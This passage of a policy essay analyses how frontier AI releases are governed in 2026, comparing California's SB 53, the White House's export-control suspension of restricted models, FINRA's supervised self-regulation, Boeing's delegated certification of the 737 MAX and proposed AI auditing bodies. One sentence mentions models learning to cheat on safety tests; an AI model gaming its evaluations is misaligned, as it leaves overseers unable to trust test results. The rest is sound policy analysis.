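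The history of the laws gives some support to the worry about interested parties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank analysis covering events up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. SB 53's findings describe published frameworks as an "industry best practice". Companies didn't necessarily dictate the text, though. Legislators may have copied the frameworks because they were the only detailed model available, and a law based on existing practice is easier to pass and follow.

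*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, counters that legislators know too little to choose a limit now. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed. California's answer is to let companies design their own risk management, collect evidence about how well it works, and use that evidence to write better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, set out this approach and summed it up as "trust but verify".

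The computing-power threshold, one of the few fixed technical numbers in these laws, shows why it makes sense to be cautious about writing such numbers into law. Computing power is easy to measure, and a company knows how much it will use before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, and a small amount of extra training can make a model much more dangerous while barely changing the total. California therefore requires officials to review its definitions every year from 2027. A legal limit on the probability of catastrophe would be even more difficult, because nobody can yet measure that probability well.

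Limited understanding of models is a good reason to let companies choose tests and safeguards for now, but a weaker reason to let them choose the limit on risk. A legislature can decide how many deaths a year are too many without understanding a model. It could adopt a provisional limit, use it to inform decisions without dictating them, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, and require any company that exceeds it to publish its reasons.

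The argument for tightening later also depends on California collecting enough evidence, and the final amendments to SB 53 reduced what it would collect. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure and limited some categories of incident to those that caused harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. CSIS reports that a duty to hire outside evaluators was added to the bill in July 2025 and removed before the final text. Near misses are especially useful for learning about rare disasters, so leaving many of them out weakens a law meant mainly to gather evidence.

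Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity to assess models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Several people who worked on the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, as it discloses. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, Michael Chen joined the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that few specialists could check a developer's claims without having worked for a developer or expecting to, though they don't refute the report's argument.

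### How the White House came to control releases

The Trump administration initially tried to prevent regulation of this kind. In December 2025 the president ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by Ball in Hyperdimensional, reports that an earlier leaked draft of an executive order had dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House before joining OpenAI, and he wrote that the essay did not represent the company's views.

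The administration changed course after Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, describing an order under which models would be released "after they've been proven safe". Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, was much milder. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

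The government's actions soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June it used export controls to block access to Mythos and Fable for anyone who was not a US citizen. Anthropic suspended the models altogether, perhaps because it could not check every user's citizenship. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies for about two weeks, at the government's request. By August, about 100 organisations had access to restricted models, and the government had published no criteria for choosing those organisations.

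Ball called the result a licensing system without known requirements. He argued that officials would keep refusing general release because they had no standard that could reassure them, and he doubted they could write a good one quickly. The administration had hired an experienced researcher to run CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, then dismissed him within days. The rest of CAISI's staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis. If so, the government was partly responsible for its own lack of knowledge, which defenders of company frameworks treat as unavoidable.

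In August the White House said it would not publish the review framework, which it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies under review therefore knew more about the rules than the people the review was meant to protect.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with six companies on 29 September, was public but weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though it could still help at companies whose boards have paid little attention to these risks. But an auditor would again have no public risk limit to check the companies against.

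### Mandate, criteria, reasons and appeal

The legitimacy of a government decision has to be tested just as a company's does. The same four questions apply to the White House as to a developer: whether it had a mandate, made its criteria public, gave reasons, and allowed appeals.

The White House has a stronger mandate than a company to decide about releases. Americans elected the president, and Congress gave the executive branch power over exports. But Congress wrote export controls mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign powers, not to decide whether an American company could offer a chatbot to the public. The review before release has a weaker legal basis. De Mooy explains that a president can't create compulsory licensing by executive order unless an existing law already gives him the power. The review still worked as a requirement, probably because developers expected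 resisting it to hurt them more than cooperating.

The government kept its criteria secret. Anthropic and OpenAI did better by publishing their capability thresholds. De Mooy accepts that officials should keep some tests classified, but she points out that the American government has for decades published the technical thresholds that bring a product under export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could similarly list the hacking abilities that trigger a review without revealing how the NSA tests for them.

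The public knows that officials were worried about security, but has seen no evidence showing whether 19 days was too long, too short or unnecessary. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. A developer's own risk report can be selective, but critics can at least examine it.

Neither system offers a proper appeal. The government set out no path for Anthropic to get its models back, and the 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. Customers such as hospitals, banks and universities had even less recourse, and found that the government could cut off a supplier without warning. People who feared a release had no way to challenge a decision to allow it, just as under a company's framework.

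The Commission's powers do better on most of these questions. Elected legislators and national governments adopted the AI Act, its text is public, and the Commission has to give reasons and hear the developer before it imposes a fine. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Outsiders are still at a disadvantage, because EU rules usually prevent them from suing over a decision addressed to someone else, and companies' reports to the AI Office are largely confidential. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is little practice to judge.

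A Semafor columnist partly defended the American secrecy, arguing that the government had little to hide because the science of testing models was about as mature as aviation safety in the 1920s. He saw the review mainly as a way to give officials early warning of new abilities, some of which they might want to use for defence or attack. The immaturity of the science is a fair explanation of why the technical standards might be poor, but it doesn't explain why the government couldn't publish the deadline, the possible outcomes or the name of the official who decides. If officials may also use a model's hacking abilities themselves, they have their own interest in who else gets the model, which makes public criteria more important.

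The suspension took a model off the market, which none of the three state laws lets officials do. Under SB 53, California could only have read Anthropic's risk assessment and perhaps fined the company for breaking its framework. If the danger in June was serious, the export order may have protected a great many people. The need for speed is a good reason to let a government act before it explains its decision, provided that it explains afterward. A law could make emergency suspensions lapse after a week unless officials publish the legal basis and a summary of the danger, and make the details available to a judge.

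The suspension also restricted access by citizenship, which is a poor predictor of who is dangerous. The order cut off an Australian who defended a hospital's network but did not target an American fraudster. The government may have had good reason to fear foreign intelligence services, but the harm fell partly on foreign defenders, who had no vote and no channel for objecting.

### What delay costs and who decides when it ends

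Ball worried mainly that each week of review would be expensive for developers, who earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months, before rivals catch up. He also argued that companies learn to improve safeguards by watching large numbers of people use them, and that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would strengthen those that already have power, including the federal government. His employer had an obvious interest in faster releases, but his argument about power would hold whoever made it.

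Delaying a release can also harm outsiders. AISI's tests suggested that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months. If so, a 30-day review that doesn't slow down open-weight models uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the time defenders would otherwise have to repair their systems. The loss is smaller if the government shares the model, or the flaws it finds, with defenders during the review. According to people who spoke to Politico, the planned review would have covered only the most advanced American products, so it would not have applied to open models from abroad.

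However, learning from large numbers of users means learning partly from harm to people who never agreed to the experiment. That may be tolerable when a filter wrongly blocks a student's homework, but it is hard to defend when a model might help someone start an epidemic, because the first failure could be irreversible. A review could therefore be short for most models and longer for those near the most dangerous thresholds.

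De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government identifies a legal power to restrict it and states its grounds for doing so. Officials would have to choose from a short list of outcomes, such as release, release with conditions, limited release or a further delay for a set time, and explain their choice in writing. This would protect developers from an endless review, but it would protect outsiders only if Congress also gave officials a suitable power to restrict releases. Without that power, officials would have to either allow the release of a dangerous model or stretch a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

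### Federal bills and the states' room to act

Congress could fix much of this. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bill that would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Under either bill, elected representatives would learn more than they do under the executive order. But audits, tests and notices would not settle how much risk a model should be allowed to pose.

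Any federal law will also have to settle whether states can keep their own AI laws. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws on AI. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress copied SB 53's requirement that companies have a safety framework, but set no limit on risk and barred states from setting one, only Congress could fulfil the promise to learn first and tighten the rules later.

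Companies reasonably object to having to follow different rules in every state, although California, New York and Illinois have so far written nearly the same ones. Congress could address this by standardising paperwork and incident reports while letting states set stricter limits on risk. If it insisted on a single national standard, it could make its override of state laws expire after three years, so that legislators would have to review the evidence and vote again.

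## How regulation is delegated in finance and aviation, and what AI lacks

Governments have struggled with AI releases partly because they employ too few specialists. A legislature can address that shortage through delegated regulation, in which private bodies that already have the skills write rules or carry out inspections, using powers granted by public law and under public supervision. American brokers and aircraft makers have worked this way for decades. Finance has a procedure worth copying for AI, while aviation shows how delegation can fail.

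### What makes a delegation lawful

A company that inspects its own products exercises public power only if a public authority has lent it that power and can take it back. A sound delegation has five elements:

- a statute that gives the private body its task and limits its power
- a standard that a public authority has written or approved
- a supervisor that checks the private body's work
- a review by an official or a court for people whom its decisions affect
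- a power to withdraw the delegation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a form of delegated regulation they called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules that suit its business and submits them to a regulator, which approves them or returns them to be made stricter. The company's own inspectors then check that staff follow the rules, and the regulator checks the inspectors. Violating the company's rules is against the law. California's SB 53 works similarly, except that no official has to approve a developer's framework.

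Ayres and Braithwaite feared that regulators would grow too close to the companies they oversaw. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the same right to take a company to court. None of the American laws on frontier AI gives outsiders anything similar.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), explained when it makes sense to let companies plan their own safety measures. A food regulator could require a particular machine, limit the bacteria in the finished product, or make each factory work out where contamination might occur and control those points. Coglianese and Lazer favoured the third approach, compulsory planning, where companies differ a lot and regulators can't easily measure the results. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, so their argument supports laws that require a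 safety framework. But a plan that suits the company may not adequately protect everyone else, so someone outside the company still has to judge whether it is good enough.

### A rule and an appeal at FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates about 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its powers come from a 1938 law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public has to join, so a firm that dislikes a rule can't simply leave. Member firms fund FINRA through fees, but its board must have more public members than industry members.

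Suppose FINRA wants to restrict how brokers sell a risky new product:

1. FINRA's staff draft a rule, often ask brokers and the public for comments, and take it to the board.
2. FINRA files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it and invites anyone to comment.
3. The SEC has 45 days, or 90 if it needs longer, to approve the rule or start proceedings on whether to reject it. Those proceedings can stretch the total to 240 days. The SEC has to test the rule against aims that Congress set, such as preventing fraud and protecting investors.
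4. If the SEC approves the rule, brokers have to follow it. Someone whom the rule harms can challenge the approval in a federal appeals court, and the SEC can later amend the rule itself.

If FINRA then accuses a broker of breaking the rule, a panel hears the case. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC reviews the evidence afresh and can reduce or cancel the penalty. Even in this well-developed system, a customer who thinks FINRA let the broker off too lightly has no equivalent right of appeal. The customer can seek compensation from the broker, but can't make the SEC reopen FINRA's decision.

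Supervision has also sometimes come late. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had neglected evidence that dealers on the Nasdaq market were keeping the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. The SEC censured the organisation, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on policing the market. Investors had been overpaying for years by then, but the SEC had the power to obtain the records and order a change.

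### How Boeing came to approve its own flight controls

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let private individuals examine, test and certify aircraft on its behalf. The FAA can withdraw this permission at any time, and anyone affected by a decision can ask the agency to reconsider it. Aviation therefore formally has all five elements. But about 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to act for the FAA, and the FAA office overseeing them had a few dozen staff. Boeing paid these employees, and from 2009 it also selected them.

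Boeing's 737 MAX had a software system called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful, raising how far it could move part of the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. False sensor readings then triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

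A committee of the US House of Representatives published the most detailed inquiry in September 2020. It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure. A separate review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it properly.

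Aviation's strict numerical limit did not help, because it covers only failures that engineers class as catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS malfunction within about four seconds, so it put the malfunction in a less serious class. An AI developer is in a similar position when it judges whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold, and a public limit is of little use if the company alone decides when it applies.

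After the crashes, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new plane. It returned part of that job to Boeing only in September 2025. Congress also required the FAA to approve the company's new representatives individually, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. Nearly all the victims were citizens of other countries, whose governments had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the plane.

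Flying became far safer during the decades when manufacturers' staff did much of the certification, so the 737 MAX does not prove that delegation can't work. Aviation had a statute, a standard and the power to withdraw delegated authority, but the FAA had too few people and too little information to supervise Boeing.

### How much power Congress can hand to private parties

The US Constitution also limits delegation. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners together set working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave companies power over rivals whose interests might conflict with theirs. Congress then passed a revised law under which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a public commission decided on them. The Court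 upheld that law in 1940.

The commission's real control over the result was decisive, and courts still look for such control. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law that empowered a private horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not modify the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks.

A federal appeals court limited FINRA's delegated power in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA had tried to expel a brokerage firm through a fast procedure that would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the decision. The court held that this was probably unconstitutional and barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the case. It did not question FINRA's general power to regulate brokers.

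In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered the universal service fund, which subsidises phone and internet connections for rural areas, schools and poorer households. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the fee that telephone companies pay. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three, because the company only advises and the FCC decides.

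Congress could therefore let a private AI body draft standards and inspect developers, as long as a federal agency had to approve the standards and could change them. If the body could also forbid a release, the developer would probably need a chance to appeal to the agency before the ban irreversibly damaged its business. A quick temporary halt would be easier to defend than a permanent one.

A purely voluntary body avoids this problem because it exercises no government power, but that also leaves it with less protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange's members to fix their commission rates, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had given the SEC authority to supervise those rates. Rival AI companies that want to agree on when to delay a release may likewise need public supervision to make their agreement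 legal.

### What the AI proposals contain

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was helping to create an industry standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were proceeding without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's provisional name and describes FINRA as its model. The authority would set standards for pre-release model testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

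Without oversight like the SEC's, the authority would resemble FINRA only slightly. No public official would approve its standards or hear appeals, and a developer could presumably leave at any time. Its founders would also dominate it, whereas no single broker dominates FINRA. If the three companies shared the costs equally, any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving.

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency designates organisations that qualify and can drop any that misrepresent their work, have serious conflicts of interest or suffer security lapses. Developers don't have to use these organisations. The agency must set up working groups that include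 engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but it has to consult consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate". The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

An earlier version of the law, described by the California Assembly, included a state commission on AI standards and let auditors assess models against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has neither, so the state will decide who is fit to assess models but won't set the level of safety they should meet.

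The second law is stricter about the auditors themselves. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove an offender from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. However, legislators weakened the limits on auditors joining companies they audit. An earlier draft banned auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bans them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

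Before he joined OpenAI, Ball (2025) made a more ambitious proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private regulators, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose to be certified by one of them, with an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private regulator could withdraw the protection from a developer that broke its standards, and the commission could withdraw the licence of a regulator that ignored violations.

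Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones, whose suppliers generally don't pay for crimes that customers commit with them. He adds that lawsuits are wasteful, since only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. But that scheme takes away most of victims' right to sue and gives them a fund to claim from instead, while the outline of Ball's plan includes no such fund. The plan is voluntary only for developers. A hospital hit by a cyberattack would lose its ordinary negligence claim because of a bargain between the developer and a regulator the developer had picked.

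In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and a large group of colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose that outside experts use confidential information to check a company's safety claims and practices, instead of testing only the finished model. They describe four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited length to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. The highest level addresses the problem the FAA had with Boeing, but auditors don't yet have the methods to provide it. The proposal also gives no one legal authority, so a law, an insurer or a large customer would have to require the audits.

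| Arrangement | Mandate | Who sets the standard | Who supervises | Route of appeal | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Federal law; compulsory for most brokers | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | SEC | FINRA's council, the SEC, then a court | Member firms |
| Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Federal law | FAA | FAA | Anyone affected can ask the FAA to reconsider | Boeing |
| Company safety frameworks | The company's own decision, though some laws now require a framework | The developer | The company's board; officials check compliance under some laws | None for outsiders | The developer |
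| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Agreement between companies | The authority | No public body | None announced | Not announced |
| SB 813 | State law; voluntary for developers | The state for auditors; nobody for models | Government Operations Agency | None named | Companies may pay their assessors, but not according to the result |
| AB 1405 | State law; compulsory for auditors it covers | The state, for auditors' conduct only | Government Operations Agency | None named; anyone can report misconduct | Auditors' fees fund the register |
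| Ball's proposal | A new law; voluntary for developers | Licensed private regulators | A government commission | None in the outline | Not set out in the outline |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | None until a law or contract requires audits | Outside standards and the company's own claims | None yet | None yet | Probably the audited companies |

### Skill, speed and who pays the auditor

The strongest argument for private bodies is their expertise. They can pay more than a government agency and hire people who have built frontier models. Ball adds that a private body can work across borders more easily than a government, and that several competing bodies could try different methods. One might specialise in open-weight models, for example, which need different safeguards because the developer can't monitor their users.

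Speed is a smaller advantage of private regulators than it seems, because their rules may need government approval. A private body can update a test within days of discovering that models have learned to cheat on it, but a FINRA rule can take eight months to pass through the SEC, and an AI company may have released two new models by then. The delay matters less for limits on risk than for tests, because the number of deaths a society will tolerate doesn't change with each model.

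Competition between auditors can also backfire. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing any one audit, and a developer can try three independent auditors and publish only the best result. The chance that at least one of them passes the model is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

This assumes all three auditors are honest. If they also depend on the developer for future business, each has a reason to be lenient. SB 813 forbids a developer from tying an auditor's payment to the result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

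Good experimental evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent checks put the figure at 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

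The effect might be smaller for AI, because a judgement about catastrophic risk is harder to recheck than a smokestack. Assigning auditors and paying them centrally would still be cheap compared with what developers spend on training. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, makes a similar suggestion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*. He writes that AI companies have often paid the organisations that now review them, and have hired away those organisations' staff with better offers. He wants companies to fund an independent nonprofit that would pay the evaluators, and Congress to authorise a self-regulatory body with power to set and enforce rules.

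David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that rules of this kind favour the largest companies. He was responding to a second essay on pacing AI by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, published on 30 November and described in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei suggested compulsory audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and a government power to block training or release. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", because big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small firms can't. If an audit cost $5 million, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and half of revenue for one earning $10 million. This is a good reason to exempt small developers of weak models, as California does with its revenue threshold, but a poor one to exempt the largest developers. A small company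 with a very dangerous model would still need an audit, perhaps with a subsidy.

### The missing public standard

Company frameworks and the planned authority lack most of the elements of lawful delegation, most importantly a standard for acceptable risk that a public authority has set or approved. The other elements depend on that standard. A supervisor needs it to judge the company's conduct, an appeal body needs it as grounds for reversing a decision, and a government that withdraws a private body's powers should be able to show what that body did wrong. The SEC could censure FINRA's predecessor because the law required that body to enforce certain rules. An auditor of an AI company, by contrast, can usually establish only that the company followed the framework it wrote for itself.

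Boeing's case is the best argument for putting supervision first, since people died despite aviation's clear standard, and AI will need strong supervision too. But investigators used the standard to show exactly where Boeing's assumptions had gone wrong, and the FAA used it to determine what Boeing had to fix before the plane could fly again. If a frontier model contributed to a disaster tomorrow, its developer could argue that the remaining risk had been "appropriate", and investigators would have no public limit to measure it against.

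No measure adopted in 2026 fully supplies this standard. California's two new laws cover only auditors, and the Illinois law lets developers set the limit. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI might publish a limit, but no public body would have approved it. The European Commission comes closest because it can challenge a developer's own criteria, but only case by case.

OpenAI's plan for a federal law would not fill the gap either, because it builds on existing state laws, which contain no limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this approach "reverse federalism". A competing plan, *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a public regulator set binding safety standards that could be tightened but never loosened. Courts would promptly review any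 emergency order. Congress has not adopted this plan.

Australia may get there sooner. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government announced a new regulator, compulsory independent evaluation and "significant penalties". Companies would have to meet standards that the government would update over time and that could include a limit on risk. But the government had not published a draft law or decided which companies it would cover.

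Congress could combine the industry's planned authority with the SEC's procedure. If the authority proposed the risk threshold from the biology example as a limit for every model, it would file the proposal with a federal agency. The agency would publish the proposal, take comments from hospitals and foreign governments as well as developers, and approve, change or reject it by a deadline. The authority's specialists would then design the tests, while the agency assigned the auditors and heard appeals from developers and outsiders. The agency would need enough specialists of its own to catch a developer that put its model in the wrong risk category, as Boeing did with MCAS.
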